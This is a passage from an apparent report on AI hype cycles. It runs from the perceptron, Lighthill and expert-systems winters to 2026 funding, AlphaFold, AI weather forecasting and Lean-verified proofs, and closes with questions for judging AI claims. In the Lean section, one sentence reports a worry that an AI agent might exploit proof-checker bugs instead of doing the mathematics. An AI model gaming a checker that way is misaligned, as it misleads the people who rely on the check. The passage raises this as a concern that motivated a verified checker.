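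Of the four episodes, this one comes closest to the usual story, because Dostert gave a date, people tested the results against human work, and funding then fell. Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor, but he objects that the committee considered only the American government's need for Russian documents and ignored trade and industry. Research went on in Europe and Japan, and Georgetown's program stayed in use at nuclear laboratories in Tennessee and Italy. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project, built a related system that led to SYSTRAN, later a well-known commercial translation program.

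### The perceptron and its limits

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, an early neural network simulated on a large IBM computer. After training on 30 to 40 squares, it correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of a field 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the newspaper that later versions would recognise people and, after one more difficult step, translate speech.

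The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. In his *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the Navy's programme manager, Marshall Yovits, explains that a government agency needs publicity to keep public support. Rosenblatt compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he also exaggerated, writing in 1959 that the machine was capable of having original ideas.

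A perceptron with one trainable layer takes inputs that are each 1 (on) or 0 (off). Its output unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the output comes on only when both inputs are on, so the unit computes "and".

It cannot compute "exclusive-or", which should be on when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

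- With neither input on, the total is 0, so 0 must not exceed t.
- With only the first input on, a must be greater than t.
- With only the second input on, b must be greater than t.
- With both inputs on, a + b must not exceed t.

The second and third conditions imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

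Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The two direct connections keep a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. A single active input gives a total of 1, so the output switches on. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off.

Exclusive-or is one of the rules a single layer cannot compute, and as inputs are added, such rules soon outnumber the ones it can. With two inputs, a single layer can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules, but with four inputs it can compute only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%. Rosenblatt's machine had another layer in front, but its connections were fixed, so training could not adapt them to the problem.

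Specialists knew early that single-layer networks could not compute some rules. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review and noted that networks with more layers could compute any such rule. The difficulty was training them. Rosenblatt had proved that a simple correction procedure would always find weights for a single layer if suitable ones existed. But when a network with hidden units made a mistake, nobody had a reliable way to work out how much each earlier connection had contributed. In 1962 Rosenblatt included the training of deeper networks in a list of fifteen unsolved problems. Backpropagation, which calculates each connection's contribution by working backwards from the output, became widely known only in the 1980s.

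In 1969 Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, published *Perceptrons* with Seymour Papert. They proved, for example, that a single trainable layer cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece if each unit feeding it sees only a limited part of the picture. For deeper networks they offered only a pessimistic guess. Papert later wrote that "funding and research energy were being dissipated" on neural networks, and Minsky told Olazaran that researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines that were going nowhere. Both worked on the rival "symbolic" approach, in which programs apply logical rules to symbols. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but that does not weaken their proofs.

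### Why neural networks lost their funding

Neural-network research was in crisis by the mid-1960s, which fits poorly with the popular account that Rosenblatt's boasts provoked a book that killed his field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had begun moving to filters and antennas that adjust themselves to a signal, and the team at the Stanford Research Institute switched to a robot that used symbolic methods. Minsky's objections had circulated since the late 1950s and probably contributed to the crisis, but Olazaran considers the book only the final push. Meanwhile, the symbolic laboratories had generous military funding and most of the access to large computers.

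The symbolic researchers had promised at least as much as Rosenblatt. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of their leaders, predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the Stanford Research Institute team, whose robot also appeared in the article, criticised the piece. But Charles Rosen, a member of that team, remembered it as useful publicity, and Olazaran thinks it helped them get money. If exaggeration alone had caused the funding cuts, symbolic AI should have suffered at least as badly as neural networks.

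Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the authority symbolic AI had gained led people to believe Minsky and Papert had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. This is partly convincing, since a proof about one layer doesn't establish what several layers can do. Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, called the standard history a romantic story with "fairytale resonances". But Olazaran understates the technical problem. Nobody could train a deeper network well, which was a good reason to refuse money for larger machines but not to abandon research on how to train them.

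The cost of hardware is another possible explanation. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, an online essay, argues that machines built for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. That is probably true of large networks, but the computers of 1970 could have run small ones with a hidden layer. Cost better explains why the networks stayed weak than why so few people worked on them. The people who did often used other names for their work, such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning".

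### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the decision to cut funding seems to have come before the evidence for it. In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill published a critical review of AI for the Science Research Council, a major funder of British academic research. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the council wanted grounds for ending its support of Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. The promise in dispute was Michie's hope for a general science of machine intelligence. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but opposed the ambitious work meant to join the two.

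One of Lighthill's main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that can choose between 10 actions at each step has 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy puzzle may be useless on a real problem. John McCarthy, who argued against Lighthill in a televised debate alongside Michie, later wrote that AI researchers had known this from the beginning. No doubt they had, but a funder could reasonably worry that the problem was still unsolved.

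British AI research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983 with the government's £350 million Alvey programme. The two kinds of work Lighthill had approved could continue as automation and as cognitive science, the study of how the mind processes information. The council apparently wanted to close the Edinburgh laboratory before Lighthill started, so his report is weak evidence that disappointment causes cuts. It does suggest that officials who already want to make cuts can use a field's record of large promises to justify them.

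### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

American AI laboratories also lost money in the 1970s, and many accounts blame Lighthill, though Haigh doubts it. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had been giving large sums to a few well-connected groups without formal competition or a commitment to deliver anything specific. During the Vietnam War, Congress decided that the military had too much influence over universities and restricted the agency to research with a direct military purpose. Histories date this rule to either 1969 or 1973. ARPA became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", and researchers had to show what their work would do for the armed forces. That change would have hurt them even if they had never exaggerated.

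People close to the cuts disagree about how much the exaggeration mattered. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised DARPA too much, felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, and so promised more. He recalled talk at the agency of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. DARPA also dropped a speech-understanding programme that it had hoped would let pilots give spoken commands. But Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official who had asked colleagues about it afterwards, said in 1984 that the speech work had lost out to newer projects and that most of the agency's AI programme had survived.

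Haigh goes further, arguing that there was no winter. The AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books. He suspects that researchers at the few elite laboratories felt the cuts most and, because they wrote the memoirs, made their own bad years seem like the whole field's.

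These figures are good evidence that interest in AI grew, but they don't measure funding. Societies could gain members while laboratories lost contracts. If a winter means a sharp fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s probably don't qualify, although a few important laboratories and British research did suffer. *To have done with AI and Internet summer* (Galanos, 2023) also argues that historians should think beyond summers and winters, partly because the development of AI was closely tied to that of the internet.

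### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

Haigh has no doubt about the next winter. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a bubble around expert systems. To build an expert system, "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and ran the rules on test cases. They traced each mistake to a particular rule and went back to the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

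The best-known example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into correct lists of parts. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though some accounts give that sum as the total for six years. In 1985 companies around the world spent over $1 billion on AI.

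Governments joined in because they feared competition from Japan, whose Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response on the scale of the space shuttle. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised Congress military uses, including self-driving vehicles, assuming that existing AI methods would work once the hardware improved.

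At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale, who had criticized flattering program names, chaired a discussion of what might go wrong. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. McDermott imagined, though he did not think it likely, that within five years the vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, start-ups would collapse and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

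The transcript does not contain the chain reaction described in later accounts of the warning, which follow Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. In those accounts, pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was frightened by large companies setting up AI groups with barely trained staff. When those groups disappointed, he thought, the companies' presidents would complain directly to the Secretary of Defense. Schank admitted that he had once promised too much himself, having told a colleague ten years earlier that he could solve some hard problems in ten years. He had not solved them.

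John McDermott disagreed with both men. He described four kinds of false expectation, such as the belief that every project would succeed, and argued that disappointed customers would mostly become better informed and try again. An audience member from a large company said his group was already avoiding the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems".

Much of what Drew McDermott had imagined came true. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its money into high-performance computing. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals. Haigh finds that by 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

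Overpromising was only one of the causes. The Reagan administration's budget cuts also reduced DARPA's AI effort. The companies that made expensive computers for running the AI language Lisp collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had become as good and cost less, which gave customers a reason to switch whatever they thought about AI.

Schank was partly right about big companies, although in Haigh's account they mostly just stopped buying. Programs meant to replace scarce experts needed other scarce experts to maintain them. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total was about $9 million, which was well worth it if the systems really saved $40 million. A smaller company with a similar staff and a tenth of the savings would have lost money.

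Some of the work survived. DARPA-funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars, and speech recognition progressed well. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that a loss of faith in the dominant methods created space for new ideas. Neural-network researchers, still using other names, were among those who benefited. AI funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the gloom lasted longer in the United States, where Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that people still worried about a winter in 1993–95, when she led the field's American society.

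### Did overpromising cause the cuts?

Relational databases, which keep most companies' records in linked tables, came out of laboratories at about the same time as expert systems, also with bold claims that other specialists disputed. Start-ups sold both technologies. The database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, is now among the world's most successful businesses. Haigh attributes the failure of expert systems largely to customers' lack of the skills to use them, a problem that had little to do with hype.

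Exaggeration still did some damage by drawing in money faster than researchers could use it well and raising the standard by which sponsors later judged them. Moravec's account suggests how the damage builds up. A laboratory that promises ten results and delivers four has done useful work, but if it must promise twelve to renew its grant, delivering five will look like a worse failure.

Whether disappointment led to a collapse seems to have depended on who was paying besides the government. Haigh writes that early AI was so exposed to government decisions because a few laboratories did most of the work, needed very expensive computers, and had almost no products to sell to anyone else. Machine translation had all three weaknesses in 1966. Expert systems had paying customers, but too few of them found the product worth the trouble.

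### Who pays in 2026

The largest AI developers now get their money from customers and investors, so a committee's report could not cut off their income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was roughly $180 million a day. That is almost as much as the American government spent on machine translation in the decade up to 1966, which was $20 million, or around $200 million in today's money.

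The other two weaknesses remain. A few companies do most of the frontier work, and their computers cost far more than any laboratory's did in the 1960s. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. That November, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

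Those who see a bubble start from that gap. If the equipment bought in 2025 lasts five years, its owners must recover about $80 billion a year from it before they pay for electricity or staff, and then recover the cost of each later year's purchases too. Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Many business customers are still disappointed with their returns. If they stopped buying, as customers for expert systems did, the developers' income would fall while their computing bills stayed the same.

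The fate of the Lisp machines suggests a second danger, which could arise even if AI works. A leading company could lose its customers to a cheaper model that does the same work, as the Lisp-machine makers lost theirs to ordinary workstations. Users would benefit, but the investors who had paid for the more expensive model would lose money.

Today's models work far better than the expert systems of the 1980s, and they keep improving. An expert system could do only what its rules covered, and each new rule made it harder to maintain. A general-purpose model can write software and summarise medical papers without a team of knowledge engineers. Revenue has also grown quickly. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion a year, five times what OpenAI alone had been earning eight months earlier. The four large technology companies can fund much of their construction from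 advertising, shopping and cloud computing profits, so they could survive a bad investment that would ruin a start-up.

Both sides could be right, because AI companies could be overpriced even if claims about AI's abilities are accurate. Many internet companies failed after share prices crashed in 2000, but internet use kept growing every year. AI investors could likewise lose a lot of money even as the technology keeps improving. People seem less likely to largely stop using AI, as they did with expert systems, because existing models would still work and someone would buy the data centres cheaply.

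Such a crash would affect applied science unevenly. Radiologists who use a finished program to read mammograms might barely notice, but a drug design company like Isomorphic Labs needs its investors to stay patient for years, however capable its models are.

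## Narrow successes that held up

Isomorphic Labs can ask its investors for patience partly because its sister company, DeepMind, built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold passed one of the strictest tests in applied science. AI has since made advances in weather forecasting and mathematics that outsiders could check just as thoroughly.

### Protein structure

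Laboratories usually measure a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and recording how they scatter X-rays, or by freezing it and imaging it with an electron microscope. This can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate the shape from the order of the amino acids instead. They have tested programs for this every two years since 1994 in a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

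CASP is a blind test of protein structure prediction. The organisers ask laboratories which structures they are about to finish measuring, and publish only the amino acid sequences. Teams send in predictions before anyone outside the laboratory has seen the measured structure, and independent assessors then compare the two. A team can't train its model on an unpublished structure, which rules out the most obvious kind of data leakage. In the latest round, CASP (2026) released sequences from May to August and received tens of thousands of predictions from more than 100 research centres.

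The best-known score, the Global Distance Test, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as they can, work out the share of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions, and average the four shares. If a prediction has 60% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, it scores 82. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

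The best team's typical score on the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any protein of known shape, stayed around 40 for the decade up to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 a redesigned version reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all proteins tested. One prediction scored 99.09, according to techyes (2020). John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved".

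AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over half a century. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably close together in the fold.

Moult's judgement has held up for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, reports that at least one team predicted the correct fold for every domain (a part of a protein that folds on its own). Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see almost no room to improve predictions of the main chain's path. CASP still tests single proteins, partly to find where predictions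 fall short of experiment, as Kryshtafovych (2025) explains in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

The structures of groups of proteins that fit together are much harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of these targets were very difficult, and each team got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. Many involved an antibody attached to its target. An antibody and a virus protein have not evolved together over millions of years, so comparing related proteins gives few clues about where they touch. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, also remains a major challenge, according to Situational Intelligence's *Hierarchical Breakdown of RNA Structure Prediction in CASP16* (2026).

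The organisers announced the 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, as Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their answers. The supercomputing centre, which supplied the news, gave rankings instead of scores. A team can come first on antibody complexes while getting most of them wrong, so the rankings don't show how much the field has improved since 2024.

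General-purpose models have started to predict protein structures too. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) describes a benchmark on which they beat the best automated programs from early CASP rounds. But those answers were published long ago, so the test is no longer blind, and Ouyang thinks the models are largely remembering them. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that AI agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search protein databases and much worse when they could not. The agents were also barely better than chance at picking their own best attempt.

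Even an accurate protein structure leaves out much of what a drug designer needs. It usually shows a single shape, but many proteins change shape as they work, as haemoglobin does when it picks up oxygen. It also doesn't show how tightly a drug will bind. A tenfold difference in binding strength may correspond to only about as much energy as one weak chemical contact, so small errors in position matter. Nor does it show what blocking the protein will do to a patient, which is where many drugs fail.

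### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters test their predictions every day on data that didn't exist when they made them. They check Monday's forecast for Thursday against Thursday's readings from thermometers, balloons and satellites. They often summarise the error by squaring each difference between forecast and measurement, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If a model forecasts 21, 18 and 25 degrees for three towns and the true temperatures are 20, 20 and 24, the squares are 1, 4 and 1, their average is 2, and the error is about 1.4 degrees.

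Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics to calculate how the air in each will change. AI models learn these changes from past weather instead. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes how a model learns to predict each recorded state of the atmosphere from the one before, then makes longer forecasts by repeatedly stepping forward from its own predictions.

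Research teams at Nvidia, Huawei, DeepMind and elsewhere showed in 2022 and 2023 that machine-learning weather models could match or beat physics-based ones. They tested mostly on past years, so the results could have suffered from data leakage or from choosing the best version after seeing the results. Live forecasting removed that doubt. On February 25, 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model many forecasters consider the best in the world, put its own AI system, AIFS, into daily service alongside that model.

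ECMWF (2025) reported that AI forecasts improved on physics-based models by up to 20%, including on the tracks of tropical cyclones. In ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the errors for most variables are 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's a few days to two weeks ahead. These are large gains over a method that meteorologists have been refining since the 1950s. According to ECMWF, its advisers also noted that AI forecasts are "less jumpy", meaning that they change less from one run to the next.

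Each AI forecast takes about 1,000 times less energy to make. Unlike many claimed speed-ups in fluid simulation, this saving is measured against a strong baseline and comes with better accuracy. But AIFS uses a coarser grid, with points about 31 kilometres apart, compared with about 9 kilometres for the physics-based model. The physics-based model would need perhaps 40 times less computing on the coarser grid, so the grid explains part of the saving but not most of it.

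The AI system also still depends on the older, physics-based one. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan point out in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that most AI weather models learn from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions, both of which come from the older system. ECMWF's developers also used physics to limit what the AI model could output, and its rain forecasts improved substantially, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

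### Record-breaking weather

Critics had good reason to doubt that AI could forecast extremes. A model trained on a few decades of weather has no examples of temperatures above the record, whereas the equations of physics still apply there. Several studies found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events more accurately than AI models.

But many of those studies compared two different kinds of forecast. Suppose a heatwave has an even chance of reaching a town where the record temperature is 40 degrees. The temperature will be 42 if the heatwave arrives and 34 if it doesn't. An early AI model, trained to minimize average squared error, will forecast 38 and always be wrong by 4 degrees, a squared error of 16. A physics-based model run once gives one possible outcome, such as 42. That forecast is perfect half the time and wrong by 8 degrees the other half, an average squared error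 of 32. The AI model scores better but never forecasts a record. If a researcher looks only at days when the heatwave came, the physics-based model looks far better.

The fair way to compare the systems is by the probability each gives to an extreme. Forecasters estimate this probability with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. If half the forecasts in the ensemble show 42 degrees, the town's forecast chance of a record is 50 percent. ECMWF introduced an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts on July 1, 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

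*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilistic AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI systems forecast extreme heat over land better in every region and at every forecast range tested, including when the heat broke records, and they missed fewer records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most of the variables it covered. One likely reason is that a record temperature in one place can be ordinary in another, so a model may have learned to forecast a record 42 degrees in Belgium from data on similar heat in Spain.

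*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead converted single forecasts into probabilities, so that consistently too-cautious forecasts would not lower a model's score. The AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking levels. Together these studies are strong evidence against the general claim that AI fails beyond its training data. They don't show that AI will forecast well in a much warmer climate decades from now, which nobody can test yet.

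### Why a machine-checked proof settles a claim

A mathematical claim can't be checked against measurements, as a weather forecast can, so other mathematicians read the proof. For a long proof this can take months, as it did for the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. A computer can do the checking if someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. The check is the same whether the proof was written by a person or by an AI model that often produces false statements.

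"Checked in Lean" can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code run without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not another one?
4. Could the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if it is stated for natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mismatch matters in practice. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that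 it did, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

### Ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems when he died in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website, marking each as "open" or "solved". In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

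Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's was not. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Hassabis, who runs the rival DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

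The mistake was failing to check the baseline, which in mathematics is what people have already proved. GPT-5 had found existing results by searching old papers, and Bloom thought that search was impressive enough without exaggeration. People with no product to sell made the same mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price announced that AI had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

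### The proofs of 2026

On January 4, 2026, less than three months after Weil's post, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. Nobody could find an earlier solution, and a separate AI tool formally checked the proof. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported four new solutions and nine old, forgotten ones from about 700 problems. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems at a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, and it averaged $300, the team spent about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

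On May 20 OpenAI announced a much bigger result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that this number could grow only very slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n to the power 1 + ε for any fixed positive ε, however small. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit for one particular ε, which refutes the conjecture because it covered every positive ε. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version with an explicit ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

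This time OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before the announcement. Nine of them, including Bloom, confirmed and explained it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation". He also admitted he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, since a program might find a counterexample by trying many things, while a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. But he bet that progress would not level off soon.

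He was right. In September OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function (the inputs for which it equals 0) lie on a single line, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described an attempt to prove the hypothesis, which failed but improved a related result.

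Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions. The statement being proved came from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had vetted. Dozens of people ran the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

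The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a burst of bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026, partly because AI had become good at finding them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result. This checker accepted Alpöge's code.

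On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Because the proof was written for human readers, they have to check it, and mathematicians are still working through it.

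Few experts had expected any of this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a second Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Both forecasts fit the pattern of low estimates that Todd recorded.

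Weil's post was still hype, because it claimed something that had not happened when he wrote it. But anyone who concluded from his embarrassment that AI could not solve open problems was wrong by January and badly wrong by November. The correction showed that his claim about ten problems was false, but it was not evidence of how good the next model would be.

### Five shared features

The three areas have five features in common, though not to the same degree.

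| Feature | Protein structure | Weather | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, clean data | About 170,000 measured structures by 2020 | Decades of reconstructed global weather | Centuries of published proofs, and a checker that can mark new attempts |
| An agreed score | Distance from the measured shape | Distance from the observed weather | The proof is valid or it isn't |
| A blind or automatic check | CASP, every two years | The weather itself, every day | Lean and its independent checkers |
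| A strong existing method to beat | Older prediction programs and laboratory measurement | The best physics-based models | What mathematicians have proved or tried to prove |
| Users who need that exact output | Biologists who study how a protein works | Forecasters and the people they warn | Mathematicians, who also want to understand the proof |

Several failed clinical tools lacked some of these features. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, lacked a suitable score and an early independent test.

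Three successes are a small sample, and some of their shared features could also appear in failures. Looking at cases that lack one of these features gives a better idea of what each contributes.

The solution to Erdős's distance problem had no automatic check when OpenAI announced it. Nine experts checked it instead, and a complete Lean version followed only on June 26, according to skybrian-links. Experts can check one important result this way, but they would struggle with hundreds. Three of the papers that OpenAI released in October, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

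For antibody complexes, a good test did not make up for missing data. CASP's blind test includes both antibody complexes and single proteins, and teams used much the same programs for both. Antibody complexes also have an agreed score, and drug companies badly want accurate predictions of them. But the evolutionary clues that help with single proteins are mostly absent for these complexes, and the test showed that the 2024 teams usually failed on the hardest ones.

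The Riemann proof is weakest on the last feature. Many theorems in the literature begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians who need only that fact can use it now. Most mathematicians wanted to know why it is true, which the checkers can't show. Alpöge said written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

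## How to judge a claim about AI in science

Most claims about AI in science come without a blind test or a machine-checked proof, and a reader usually has a press release, perhaps a paper, and a few minutes. Seven questions, taken in order, are enough to judge most of these claims. It helps to decide what would count as a good answer before looking at the results. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, warns that people who skip this step adjust their expectations to fit the results.

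### Seven questions

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the team do? | "The model ranked 30 drugs, and we tested the top five on cells." | "AI discovered a treatment." |
| What was the baseline? | The best existing method, at the same accuracy or cost | An outdated method, or none |
| Could the model have seen the test data? | No, because the results did not exist when the team built it | The team doesn't say |
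| Who checked the result? | People with no stake in it, who had the data and the code | Only the developer |
| Did it hold in use? | Patients or users did better in ordinary conditions | A high test score and a launch date |
| Which stage does it speed up? | The slowest one, with times for the whole process | One stage, with no figure for the rest |
| What does the wider promise assume? | A list of assumptions, with evidence for each | "This is only the beginning." |

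The first question is the most important. If a claim specifies an input, an output and a score, it concerns a narrow task and the next five questions apply directly. If nobody can identify them, the claim is a grand plan, and a reader has to break it into parts before judging it.

A claim shouldn't be marked down for lacking evidence that can't exist yet. A company that chose its drug two years ago can't have ten years of patient results, so their absence only limits what a reader should believe for now. Evidence that a model helps in use can also outweigh poor accuracy. The trial in Cleveland found a benefit from Epic's first sepsis model despite its poor accuracy, and a hospital planning to use the model in the same way should care more about that trial than about the accuracy score.

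Asking a second chatbot is a weak way to check a claim. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a scientist who is wrong faces criticism and replication attempts, and that consulting more AI systems is unlikely to create the same pressure because their answers converge. This objection doesn't apply to a proof checker like Lean.

### How far to trust a published success

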